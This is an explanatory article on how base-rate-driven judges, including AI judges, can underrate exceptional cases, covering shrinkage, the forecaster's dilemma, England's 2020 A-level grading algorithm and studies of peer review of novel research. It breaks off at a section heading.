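# How AI judges that rely on base rates treat exceptional cases

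## Base rates, shrinkage and what counts as suppressing an outlier

Institutions increasingly use AI systems as judges to mark essays, score research papers, rank job applicants and estimate the probability of future events. These judges draw on what similar cases were like in the past. The past cases that a judge compares with a new one are the reference class, and the base rate is how often something is true in that class. For example, if a journal has accepted 8% of past submissions, the base rate of acceptance for the next paper is 8%, before the judge knows anything about it.

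Judges that take base rates into account are more accurate on average, but they tend to rate a genuine outlier, the rare case that really is far from the rest of its class, as more ordinary than it is, because the record of the class pulls its rating towards the average. This is sometimes an error, but it can also be the best any judge could have done with the evidence, and the case looks mistreated only because later events revealed how good it was. A judge suppresses a genuine outlier when it rates the case lower, or nearer to the average, than the available evidence warrants. A low rating that the evidence did warrant is caution, even if it turns out to be wrong. Distinguishing suppression from caution takes some probability theory, nearly all of which predates AI.

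### How a base rate combines with evidence

A judge starts with a prior, meaning what it believes about a case before looking at the evidence specific to it. The base rate is the usual source of the prior. The judge then looks at the individual evidence, which is information about the case itself and not about its class. Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine the two, and it is simplest in odds:

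odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is exceptional, and that a judge sees a sign that appears in half of exceptional cases and in 0.5% of ordinary ones. The sign has a likelihood ratio of 100, which is strong evidence by most standards. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 100 gives odds of 100 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. Counting cases gives the same result. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are exceptional, and the sign appears in 50 of those and in about 500 ordinary ones. A judge with no other evidence cannot tell the 50 from the 500, so it has to give each of them the same 9% probability of being exceptional.

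More evidence can still overcome a low base rate. A second, independent sign of the same strength multiplies the odds by 100 again and raises the probability to about 91%.

People who rely on intuition tend to skip this calculation. In the best-known experiment, Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told one group of volunteers that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told a second group that the numbers were reversed. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the odds should have differed between the groups by a factor of about 5.4 for every description, but the average answers were 50% and 55%. The researchers had written one description, of a man called Dick, to give no hint of his profession, and the median answer for him was 50% in both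 groups. When volunteers received no description, they correctly answered 30% and 70%, so even an uninformative description was enough to make them ignore the base rate.

A second experiment showed that people ignore base rates even when they distrust the other evidence. Kahneman and Tversky gave 114 psychology graduate students a personality sketch of "Tom W.", a tidy and rather mechanical young man, and asked which subject he was probably studying. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although volunteers in another group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The sketch supposedly came from projective tests, and the graduate students guessed that predictions from such tests are right only 23% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that a judge may ignore the base rate only when it expects to be infallible.

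Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, studied why people neglect base rates. One of her problems concerned a city where 85% of cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Multiplying the prior odds of 15 to 85 by a likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 12 to 17, or a 41% probability that the cab was green. The median answer was 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy. After trying about 45 such problems on some 1,500 people, Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore base rates because they think them irrelevant, but use a base rate when it seems to have a causal link to the case. Because of findings like these, advice on good judgment often starts with the base rate.

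Current language models no longer have much trouble with the arithmetic of combining a base rate with evidence. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave several models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, problems that stated a base rate and a test's accuracy as numbers. Their direct answers were very close to the exact Bayesian ones. Older or smaller models did much worse when the figures were embedded in a story. With reasoning switched off, GPT-4o mini missed by 11 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B by 30, though on only four problems each. The harder task for a good model is choosing the reference class and deciding how strong the evidence is, since real cases seldom come with a stated base rate or test accuracy.

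### Shrinkage

Many judges estimate an amount, such as the quality of an essay, and do not have to answer yes or no. The counterpart of Bayes' rule for amounts is shrinkage, which means moving an estimate for one case towards the average of its class, by more when the individual evidence is noisier. Suppose that true levels in a class follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. Suppose also that each score equals the true level plus normal noise with standard deviation n. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then

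estimate = m + w × (score − m), where w = s² / (s² + n²)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. When the score has no noise, w is 1 and the judge can take the score as it stands. As the noise grows, w falls towards 0 and everyone's estimate approaches the class average.

If a population has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and a test's noise also has a standard deviation of 15, the weight on a score's distance from the mean is 225/450, or one half. (A real intelligence test is much more reliable.) A person who scores 145 is 45 points above the mean, so the estimate is 100 + 22.5 = 122.5.

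This harsh-looking result follows from how rare very high true levels are. Only about 1.4 people in 1,000 have a true level of 145 or more, but about 17 in 1,000 score that high. Most of those high scorers are able people with a lower true level who had a lucky day. Of those who score exactly 145, fewer than 2 in 100 have a true level of 145 or more.

If the same people took the test again, their second scores would average 122.5. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Part of an extreme result is usually luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next attempt. People find this hard to see. Kahneman and Tversky told 108 graduate students that somebody had scored 140 on an intelligence test with random error, and asked for a range that would very probably contain the true score. 73 of the students gave a range centred on 140. Kahneman and Tversky also described flight instructors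 who noticed that trainees usually flew worse after praise for an excellent manoeuvre, and concluded that praise does harm. But trainees who have just flown unusually well tend to do worse next time whatever anybody says to them.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested shrinkage on real records and deliberately included an outlier. They used the batting averages (hits per official time at bat) of 18 baseball players over their first 45 times at bat in 1970 to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. Shrinking every player's average towards the group average cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale transformed to equalise the noise, and improved the estimate for 15 of the 18 players.

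The outlier was Roberto Clemente, whom other seasons had shown to be an exceptionally good hitter. He started the season at .400, the formula estimated .290, and he went on to hit .346. Efron and Morris then limited how far the formula could move any player's estimate from his own record. A loose limit put Clemente at .334 and slightly reduced the total error. A tighter one put him at .351, close to his later average, but made the total error larger than it had been under full shrinkage. The tighter limit also worsened the estimate for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and hit .316 afterwards. Full shrinkage had raised his estimate to .244, while the tighter limit held it at .218. A prior with heavier tails than the bell curve also shrinks extreme scores less, because it treats extreme true abilities as less improbable. Neither method can identify in advance which extreme starts are due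 to luck.

### Why an ideal judge underrates exceptional people

In the earlier population with a mean of 100, people whose true level is 145 have scores that average 145, because noise raises their scores as often as it lowers them. The ideal judge halves each score's distance from 100, so its estimates for these people average 122.5, which is 22.5 points too low.

Now consider everyone the same judge puts at 122.5. These are the people who scored 145, and their true levels average 122.5, as estimated. This doesn't contradict the earlier calculation, because the two concern different groups. The judge's own estimates are enough to identify this group, but identifying the people whose true level is 145 requires knowing the truth, which the judge could not see.

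In *Transposed Conditionals, Shrinkage, and Direct and Indirect Unbiasedness*, Senn (2008) explains that an unbiased measurement in medical research is right on average for a given true effect, but the true effect need not on average equal a given measurement. Inferring the second from the first is like inferring that all Europeans are Greek because all Greeks are European. Senn simulated 100,000 trials in which the treatments' true effects came from a bell curve around zero. In the 25,228 trials with statistically significant early results, the measured effects averaged 1.38 and the true effects 1.16. Shrinking the measurements by the standard formula brought their average to 1.15.

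Underrating cases that later prove exceptional does not by itself prove that a judge made an error. Publishers would have turned down some great novels even if they had all used the evidence perfectly. To find out whether they did, we would also need to know about the manuscripts that looked just as promising and came to nothing.

None of this makes the cost to exceptional people imaginary. A judge who takes every score at face value has an average squared error of 225 for the people truly at 145, against 562.5 for the ideal judge. Over the whole population the figures are 225 and 112.5. Exceptional people therefore do better under the judge who is worse for everybody taken together. Better evidence is what serves both, as the same formula shows when the noise changes:

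| Standard deviation of the noise | Weight on the score | Estimate for a score of 145 | Average underrating of people truly at 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 140.5 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 122.5 | 22.5 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 109 | 36 |

Shrinkage also narrows the range of the estimates. When the noise and the true levels both have a standard deviation of 15, the ideal judge's estimates have a standard deviation of 10.6. Some judges go further and show scale compression, the habit of using a narrower range of scores than the quality of the cases warrants. To show this, a critic has to compare the judge's range with the range its evidence could support, because even the ideal judge's estimates vary less than the true levels.

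### The forecaster's dilemma

Forecasting the size of an event raises the same problem as estimating a person's true level. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a quantity with a standard deviation of 1, where one third of the variance is predictable and two thirds is chance. Their "perfect" forecaster states the predictable part, and their "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. Over 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against the perfect forecaster's 2.12. In this simulation, when the outcome is 3, the perfect forecast had on average been only 1.

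The forecaster's dilemma arises when people examine forecasts only after an extreme event has happened. Forecasters who always predict extremes then look best, and honest ones look incompetent. As Lerch and colleagues recount, the press attributed superior foresight to economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake, which they had not warned the public about. The scientists' acquittal became final in 2015.

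The dilemma arises only where events are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part of their quantity large enough, the perfect forecaster also did best on the extreme cases. If an AI judge has weak evidence, it is fair to say that nobody could have foreseen an exceptional case it missed, but this defense weakens as the evidence improves.

The remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) illustrates this with a supermarket that forecasts the sales of each item. The forecasts for items that sold nothing on a given day will all have been too high, because a forecast of average sales is above zero for anything that ever sells. The forecasts for the best-selling items will mostly have been too low, but neither pattern shows that the forecasts are faulty. A useful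 check is to take all the items with a forecast of, for example, ten sales and see whether they sold ten on average.

### Three tests for suppression

If hindsight alone can't show that a judge is at fault, one other test is to take all the cases it gave the same score and check whether that score was right on average. This tests calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) calls predictions for any finite set of cases calibrated if they add up to the number of events that occur. A hundred applicants with a 9% chance of being exceptional should include about nine who are. If they include 20, the judge is underestimating these applicants' chances. If the people a judge puts at 122.5 actually average 130, it is shrinking its estimates too much.

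Calibration has two weaknesses as a test. First, a judge can pass it while ignoring the individual evidence. If a group's average score is 100, a judge that gives everyone in it 100 is calibrated but useless. It helps to split cases with the same score by something the judge could have seen, such as an unusual career path, and check each group separately. Second, outcomes can be missing. An employer learns how the applicants it hired turned out but usually learns nothing about those it rejected, who would include most of the suppressed outliers.

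Another test is whether a second judge, given the same information, does better on the exceptional cases. If it does, the original judge failed to use evidence it had. Both judges need the same information because otherwise the second might do better only by knowing more. A fan who remembered Clemente's earlier seasons could easily have beaten Efron and Morris's formula, which had only 45 times at bat to work with. The fan's success would show that the formula needed more data. Whoever builds a judge can still be at fault for withholding readily available evidence, but making the judge more cautious or bolder would not fix that.

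The comparison must also count false alarms, or the extremist would win it. Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted versions of proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. One such rule grades the probability each forecaster gave to values above a high threshold, even on occasions when nothing extreme happened. Under this rule, the perfect forecaster's average penalty was 0.018 and the extremist's was 0.575. It is strong evidence of suppression if a rival judge still does better under such a rule, but not if the rival spots more outliers only by calling more cases outliers.

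The remaining test is to change only the class label, keep the individual evidence fixed, and see whether the verdict moves by more than the label's information warrants. Accuracy justifies some movement. Suppose two schools have mean levels of 100 and 110, with the other figures as before. A pupil who scores 145 should get an estimate of 122.5 at the first school and 127.5 at the second. The warranted gap is the difference between the class means multiplied by the weight given to the class mean, here 10 × 0.5 = 5 points. If swapping the school's name moves the verdict by 12 points, the evidence doesn't justify 7 of them. With a more precise test, whose noise is only 5, the warranted gap drops to 1 point. It is therefore suspicious if the label still has a large effect when the individual evidence is good.

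Even a warranted gap can be unfair. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) restates a 1977 result by the economists Aigner and Cain that a rational decision-maker with noisy evidence treats people of equal expected ability equally, and therefore treats people of equal true ability differently according to their group. Whether a school or an employer may do this is a question of law and ethics, not of accuracy.

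In practice, the label's information also has to be measured, because a judge may hold a false belief about a class and apply it with perfect consistency. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reviewed economists' empirical research on discrimination published between 1990 and 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of the papers considered inaccurate beliefs. Deleting the label may also change nothing. In the model of *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, other observable facts about the applicants fully account for the difference between the groups, and a ban on considering group membership has no effect on the disparities. A judge that relied on such facts would pass a test that only swapped the label. To catch it, a tester would have to vary the facts that stand in for the label, some of which are also evidence about the individual.

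## England's 2020 exam grading algorithm

In March 2020 the British government closed England's schools because of Covid-19 and cancelled the summer exams. These included A levels, which students usually take at 18 and which universities use to choose between applicants. The exam regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to award about 718,000 A-level grades, on a scale from A* down to E, with U for a fail. It chose a statistical model that predicted each school's results in each subject, mainly from the results of that school's earlier students. Those earlier students were the reference class for the school's 2020 students. The model was a fixed set of formulas and involved no machine learning, so its effect on an exceptional student can be traced exactly.

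### How the model assigned grades

Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and for a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual's technical report on the model, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, gives the example of a school with 35 students in one subject. The model began with the school's results over the previous three years, when 6 of its 89 students (6.7%) got an A*.

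The next step adjusted this record for the ability of the 2020 students, as measured by their GCSEs, the exams that students take at 16. Ofqual sorted students nationally into ten bands by average GCSE grade and worked out how often each band went on to get each A-level grade. In the example subject, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, against 9.2% of the second band and 0.5% of the fifth. At these national rates, 5.2% of the school's earlier students should have got an A*, and 6.5% of its 2020 students. The model added the difference to the school's past record:

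predicted share = past share + match rate × (expected share in 2020 − expected share in the past)

The match rate reduces the adjustment when GCSE records are missing. It was 0.89 here, so the predicted share of A*s was 6.7% + 0.89 × (6.5% − 5.2%) = 7.9%.

The model then assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Since 7.9% of 35 students is 2.8, the first three students got an A*. The next five got an A, and so on down to the last student, who got a U. Finally, the exam boards shifted the grade boundaries for the whole country to bring the totals in each subject close to a national prediction. This changed the grades of the students nearest to a boundary first.

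In a class of this size, the teachers' proposed grades had no effect. A student's GCSE results counted only through the prediction for the whole class, and coursework and mock exams counted only if they influenced the teachers' ranking. Only a student's rank determined which of the class's grades they received.

Ranking first in a class is weak evidence that a student is exceptional, because every class has a student who ranks first. In an ordinary class, a very good student and a brilliant one are both likely to rank first, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

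### A class of 25 with no recent top grades

Suppose a school has 25 students in a subject, nobody there has got an A* in the past three years, and the class has the same GCSE profile as earlier ones. The predicted share of A*s is then zero. Under the model's rounding rule, the top student in a class of 25 got an A* only if the predicted share was at least 2%, which is half a student. Even one A* among the previous 75 students would have raised the share to only 1.3%, which is still too low.

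A brilliant student could raise the prediction slightly through her own GCSEs. If she was in the top band and replaced a student in the fifth, the predicted share rose by (36.1 − 0.5) / 25, or 1.4 percentage points, which was still too little for an A*. Better GCSEs could not help her because there was no higher band. Even if her teachers were certain that she deserved an A* and her mock exam was the best in the country, she would still get an A. A second student as strong as her would raise the share to 2.8% and secure her the A*. Otherwise, she could get one only if the national boundary dropped far enough, which did not depend on her ability.

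Class size doesn't affect this result, because one student in a larger class adds less to the predicted share of a grade but also needs a smaller share to receive it. In effect, the best student at such a school could get a grade only if her GCSE results alone made that grade more likely than not. That would be a sensible guess for a judge with no other evidence, but her teachers had plenty of other evidence about her.

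The same arithmetic could fail a student at the bottom of a class. FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020) describes a school where the model cut the share of A*s from 12.5% to 5.7% and predicted that 2.3% of grades would be Us, although no earlier student had got one. In a class of 25, 2.3% is enough to give the lowest-ranked student a U before any change in the national grade boundaries.

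### Small classes

A school's record is a poor guide if only a few students have taken the subject, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the smaller number) of the 2020 entry and the total entry over the previous three years. Below 5, students got their teachers' grades. Above 15, grades came from the model alone. In between, Ofqual blended the two. If a school entered the same number of students every year, classes of three or fewer got teachers' grades and classes of ten or more got the model's.

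The shrinkage formula also gives less weight to a record with little data. But teachers' grades were generous, and Ofqual did not correct for this in the smallest classes. According to Ofqual, 69% of the schools and colleges offering music had few enough entrants to receive teachers' grades, compared with 8% for psychology. The share of grades at A or above rose by 16.5 percentage points in music and by 0.5 in psychology. It rose by 4.7 points at fee-paying independent schools and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual replied that changes differ between types of school in any year, but independent schools tend to have smaller classes, so the rule probably explains part of the gap.

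Ofqual also considered a formula that would have kept some weight on teachers' grades in classes of every size, including about 14% in the class of 25. It rejected the formula because results in fairly large classes would still have differed noticeably from the statistical prediction. The formula would not have helped the brilliant student anyway, because it combined two predictions for the whole class and did not include a separate assessment of her. If she had been the only student with a proposed A*, the blended share of A*s would have been 1.8%.

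### Teachers' grades and the model's accuracy

Ofqual had good reason to adjust teachers' grades. If it had accepted them all, the share of A*s would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so accepting every grade would have penalised students with stricter teachers. The education secretary had told Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to earlier years, and the model roughly did so, with 8.9% at A* and 27.6% at A or above.

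The algorithm lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades, or about 281,000. It lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, and it raised 2.2%. Teachers' grades were too high on average, so most of these reductions are not evidence of suppression.

Ofqual tested the model by using data from earlier years to predict the results of 2019. Among schools with at least ten students in a subject, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. That is a lenient standard, because giving everybody a B would have been within one grade for 68% of the 2019 entries. Ofqual also found that the model predicted the exact grade about as often as ordinary marking produces the grade a senior examiner would give.

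The test had a serious flaw. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked students by the marks they got in the exam it was trying to predict. George Constantinides, a professor at Imperial College London, told the Science Media Centre that this exaggerated the model's accuracy.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how the model treated exceptional students. In A-level biology, Ofqual found that the model was less accurate for schools with weaker past results. Ofqual argued that these schools were not disadvantaged, because the errors were not biased in either direction. But a model can predict a school's overall results correctly while grading its best student too low and others too high.

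### Objections and withdrawal

Critics saw the problem before the results came out. A research centre at University College London warned that the model could penalise high achievers at schools with poor records, according to *Halfon right*, published by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. On 6 August, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) called on regulators to consider adjustments for individuals instead of relying mainly on rankings and school records. It also warned that rankings were uncertain, especially in the middle of a class. For the best student in a class, the ranking was probably the most reliable part of the process, and the harm came from the limit that the school's record set on grades.

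Ofqual had considered predicting each student's grade separately but decided against it. It thought the correlation between GCSE and A-level results, 0.57 to 0.71, was too weak to decide an individual's grade, and such predictions would have overridden the teachers' rankings. This is a fair objection to relying on GCSEs alone, but recent studies had found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' estimates and actual grades. Ofqual treated this as a reason to trust the rankings, but it was also a reason to use the estimates themselves, after correcting them for optimism.

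Ofqual had a stronger case for refusing to give schools credit for recent improvement. The Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, objected that this would hurt schools that were turning themselves around. But only 0.8% of schools had improved their GCSE results by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016, so a recent improvement was weak evidence of another.

Ofqual's guidance on appeals, issued on 6 August, mentioned unusually able students who did not fit their school's past pattern. HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020) reported this but questioned whether schools could produce the evidence required. Students received their results on 13 August, and after four days of protest the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that students then got the higher of their teachers' grade and the model's. Ofqual (2020) apologised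 to MPs on 2 September for the distress it had caused. The reversal removed the limit on exceptional students, but it also kept the inflation in teachers' grades, so a top grade became weaker evidence that a student was exceptional.

The Royal Statistical Society and Ofqual later argued about who had been consulted. The society complained that a confidentiality agreement stopped its fellows from commenting on the chosen model. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, replied that the arrangement was "normal and entirely ethical" (Research Live, *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms*). A minister told the House of Lords that a member of the society had sat on Ofqual's expert group (Hansard, 2020).

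Later reviews mostly looked at other questions. In March 2021, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* drew lessons from the grading models of all four UK nations. Ashby and Witherspoon had requested the review for the Royal Statistical Society but had not asked for it to cover individual results. According to TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020*, Ofqual's own study found that the teachers' grades were on average about half a grade higher than the grades of earlier years. Most relationships between grades and the characteristics of students and schools had barely changed.

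### Was it suppression?

With the same GCSEs, coursework and proposed grade, the brilliant student would have got an A* if she had come first in a class of 25 at a school with a predicted A* share of 7.9%, as in Ofqual's example. Some difference between schools may be justified, because they vary in how well they teach and how generously they grade. That difference should shrink as the evidence about an individual student improves, but the model kept it the same however good the evidence was. Ofqual collected teachers' grades but ignored them for larger classes, so the model did mark down some truly exceptional students. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on algorithmic bias, similarly accepts adjustments based on a school's record but calls it unfair to make individuals' grades follow that record in such detail.

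Nobody can check the model's calibration for 2020, because the summer exams never took place. Researchers could do a partial check with the 2019 results by counting how many top-ranked students in the highest GCSE band got an A* at schools with no recent A*. The predicted share of 1.4% in the class of 25 amounts to 0.36 of a student, or roughly a 36% chance of one A*, and rounding reduced this to none. The Education Policy Institute (2020), a think tank, criticised Ofqual for giving students a single grade despite the uncertainty in both the rankings and the school's record, and suggested reporting a band of grades instead.

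Teachers would have recognised more of the exceptional students, but they would also have awarded nearly twice as many A*s as in 2019, much as a forecaster who always predicts extremes catches every extreme event. A better alternative would have been to keep the model but limit how far its grades could differ from the teachers'. Taylor later wrote that Ofqual had considered and rejected such a limit, the education magazine Tes reported. He thought it would have prevented some "inexplicable" changes with little effect on the overall results, because only 2% of grades had moved by more than one grade. The share calculated from the technical report is about 3.5%, or 25,000 grades, which is still small. A one-grade limit would have protected those students, but not a student whose teachers proposed an A* and who got an A.

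## Human peer review of novel research

Scientific journals and research funders use peer review, in which other scientists assess the work, to decide what to publish or fund. Scientists have long complained that reviewers favour safe research and turn down the most original. Developers train AI reviewers partly on human reviews and measure them against human verdicts, so an AI reviewer that copied a human bias against original work would look accurate.

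Some good evidence suggests that reviewers penalize very novel proposals, where they judge an idea before anybody has tried it. For finished papers, the evidence mostly suggests the opposite.

### An experiment with 150 proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real competition at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150 single-author proposals, each about six pages long. The 12 winners got $2,500 each. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished medical scientists as reviewers and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, for a total of 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers worked alone, without knowing who had written the proposals, and scored each one from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on "disease care, patients,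 or research".

To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard keywords from the US National Library of Medicine, about 12 on average. The researchers then checked whether each pair of a proposal's keywords had appeared together in any of the 21 million papers in the PubMed database. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs. If 20 of those pairs were new, its novelty would be 20/66, or about 30%. The researchers ranked the proposals by this share.

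The most novel proposals scored 2.7 points out of 10 lower than the least novel, after adjusting for how harshly each reviewer marked, the proposal's topic, the author's publication record and features of the text such as the number of references. Scores rose with novelty at first, so moderately novel proposals did best, and almost all of the drop occurred among the most novel fifth. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an earlier version of the study, reported that an increase in novelty of one standard deviation lowered a proposal's rank by about 7 places out of 150.

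The estimate is less certain than one would expect from 2,130 pairs. The researchers could randomize reviewers but not novelty, so they had to adjust for other differences between proposals. They had the data to do this only for authors from the host university, which left 689 pairs, or about 50 proposals at 14 reviewers each. Without the adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, so it may have been zero.

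Boudreau and colleagues point out that the penalty generally grew as they adjusted for more variables, and they take this as a sign that no hidden flaw in the novel proposals explains it. That argument is reasonable, but the pattern also means that very novel proposals scored lower than their authors' records and other features would have predicted, while their actual scores were not much lower than those of other proposals.

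### Why reviewers might mark novel ideas down

The researchers also measured how close each proposal was to the reviewer's own research. Reviewers gave lower scores to work closer to their own, with a difference of about one point between the closest and most distant proposals. Because they assigned proposals to reviewers at random, the researchers could conclude that closeness must have caused this difference. Random assignment also helped them test three explanations of the novelty penalty.

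One possible explanation was self-interest. If reviewers wanted to promote or protect their own line of research, a proposal's closeness to their own work and its closeness to existing work in general should have shifted their scores in the same direction. Instead, they gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work and higher scores to proposals close to existing work in general. They also weren't especially hard on novel proposals close to their own work, which would have threatened them most.

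Another explanation was that novel proposals are harder to judge. That would make reviewers disagree more about these proposals without necessarily lowering the average score. But scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for the others.

The researchers favored bounded rationality as the explanation, the idea that people have limited capacity to process information and rely on shortcuts. A specialist notices more of the faults in a proposal from her own field. When an idea goes beyond what anybody in the field knows, she interprets it with concepts that don't fit and undervalues it.

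But Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel projects turn out worse on average. Innovation Growth Lab's *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, a summary of the experiment, suggests that reviewers may have taken lower success rates into account. In that case, they were applying a base rate, and the low scores may have been accurate. The researchers replied that novel projects should also vary more in quality, so accurate scores for them should have varied more.

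This reply is weaker than it looks, because shrinkage narrows the range of accurate scores. If ordinary proposals resemble the earlier example, where true levels and noise both had a standard deviation of 15, the ideal estimates have a standard deviation of 10.6. If novel proposals have standard deviations of 20 for quality and 32 for noise, their ideal estimates also have a standard deviation of 10.6. Accurate reviewers might therefore produce equally spread scores for both groups.

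In the 2012 version, doubts about feasibility could account for less than half of the penalty, which is a better argument against the base-rate explanation. But the experiment did not measure how good the projects were, so it can show that reviewers scored very novel ideas lower than otherwise similar ones, but not that those scores were too low.

Reviewers seem to pay more attention to what could go wrong than to what could go right. In an experiment with mock reviews, *Peer review* (2022) varied the risks and weaknesses described in comments on a proposal. The risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than the proposal's strengths did.

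Expert knowledge can also work in an applicant's favour. Boudreau and colleagues discuss a 2015 study in which Danielle Li examined committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Applicants who cited committee members' work were more likely to win a grant. But the committees' decisions on these applicants matched a citation-based measure of quality more closely, which suggests that the members knew more about them as well as liking them more.

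### Journals that prefer novel papers

Karim Lakhani, one of the researchers behind the grant experiment, later helped produce the main opposing evidence, *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022). The study covered 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 journals in the physical sciences.

"Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact" measured a paper's novelty from the journals it cited. For every pair of journals in a reference list, the study compared how often papers cite the two together with how often they would if citations were shuffled at random. It then ranked each paper's pairs from least to most common relative to chance. A paper counted as novel if its 10th-percentile pair was very unusual, and as conventional if its median pair was common, so a paper could score high on both.

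On average, the journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts in the data. The most novel fifth had an acceptance rate 5.9 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth, after adjustment for other features. The most conventional fifth had a rate 19.9 points higher than the least conventional fifth. Papers that put a few unusual combinations into a familiar setting generally did best.

The preference for novelty came more from editors than from reviewers. Across the journals with data on reviews, reviewers' recommendations were only weakly related to novelty, although reviewers in the physical sciences slightly favoured it. Reviewers disagreed no more about novel papers than about others. Among papers that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth at a rate 7.0 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth. At *Cell*, the difference was 18.1 points.

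A gap in the data may have inflated these figures. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty from published papers, but could not find published versions of 46% of the manuscripts *Cell* had rejected, compared with 5% of those it had accepted. If the untraced manuscripts were unusually novel, journals were less welcoming to novel work than they appear. However, novelty also predicted acceptance in a smaller set of *Cell* manuscripts for which the researchers had the original files.

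Information Matters' *Higher novelty, longer handling process* (2022) describes research by Liang, Mao and Li on about 700,000 publications, which found that journals took longer to handle more novel papers.

### Reconciling the results

Different measures of novelty explain part of the conflict. The grant experiment measured the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that were new, so its most novel proposals departed from earlier research in many ways at once. In the journal study, a paper could count as highly novel because of a small minority of its references. The papers in that study most similar to a proposal with many new keyword pairs may be those with little conventional content, and most of the journals tended to reject those too.

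The stage of review probably matters more. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers select against surprising ideas as proposals but in favour of them as papers, because only papers come with results. Suppose a reviewer gives a surprising claim a 5% chance of being true and an unsurprising one a 60% chance. Before either team does the research, the unsurprising project looks like the safer use of money. Now suppose both teams get results that are 50 times more likely if their claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the surprising claim rises to 72%, and that of the other to 99%. The surprising paper raises the reviewer's estimate by 67 percentage points, compared with 39 for the other, so a journal that wants to publish important news should prefer it.

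A study of grant renewals fits this account. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 funding cycles of the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. When a cycle ends, the scientist can apply for another, and reviewers can then see what the first one produced. Novelty was an advantage in these renewals, although the field was again medicine and novelty was again measured using pairs of keywords.

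| Study | What reviewers judged | What counted as novel | Result for novel work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Ideas that nobody had tried | Keyword pairs that no earlier paper had combined | Lower scores for the most novel fifth |
| Azoulay and Greenblatt | Renewal of grants with some results | Keyword pairs that first appeared within the previous three years | More renewals |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Finished papers | Unusual pairs of journals in the reference list | More acceptances |

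The comparison is imperfect because the renewal study included only grants that had already passed review once, which excluded any novel ideas that reviewers had initially refused to fund.

Most of the evidence in these studies concerns biology and medicine, so field matters less, but journals differ. Editors at *Cell* were less likely to send highly conventional papers to reviewers, while editors elsewhere were more likely to do so. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that editors at a leading journal may want it to stand out from its competitors, or may have the time and expertise to assess difficult ideas properly.

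### Risk as distinct from novelty

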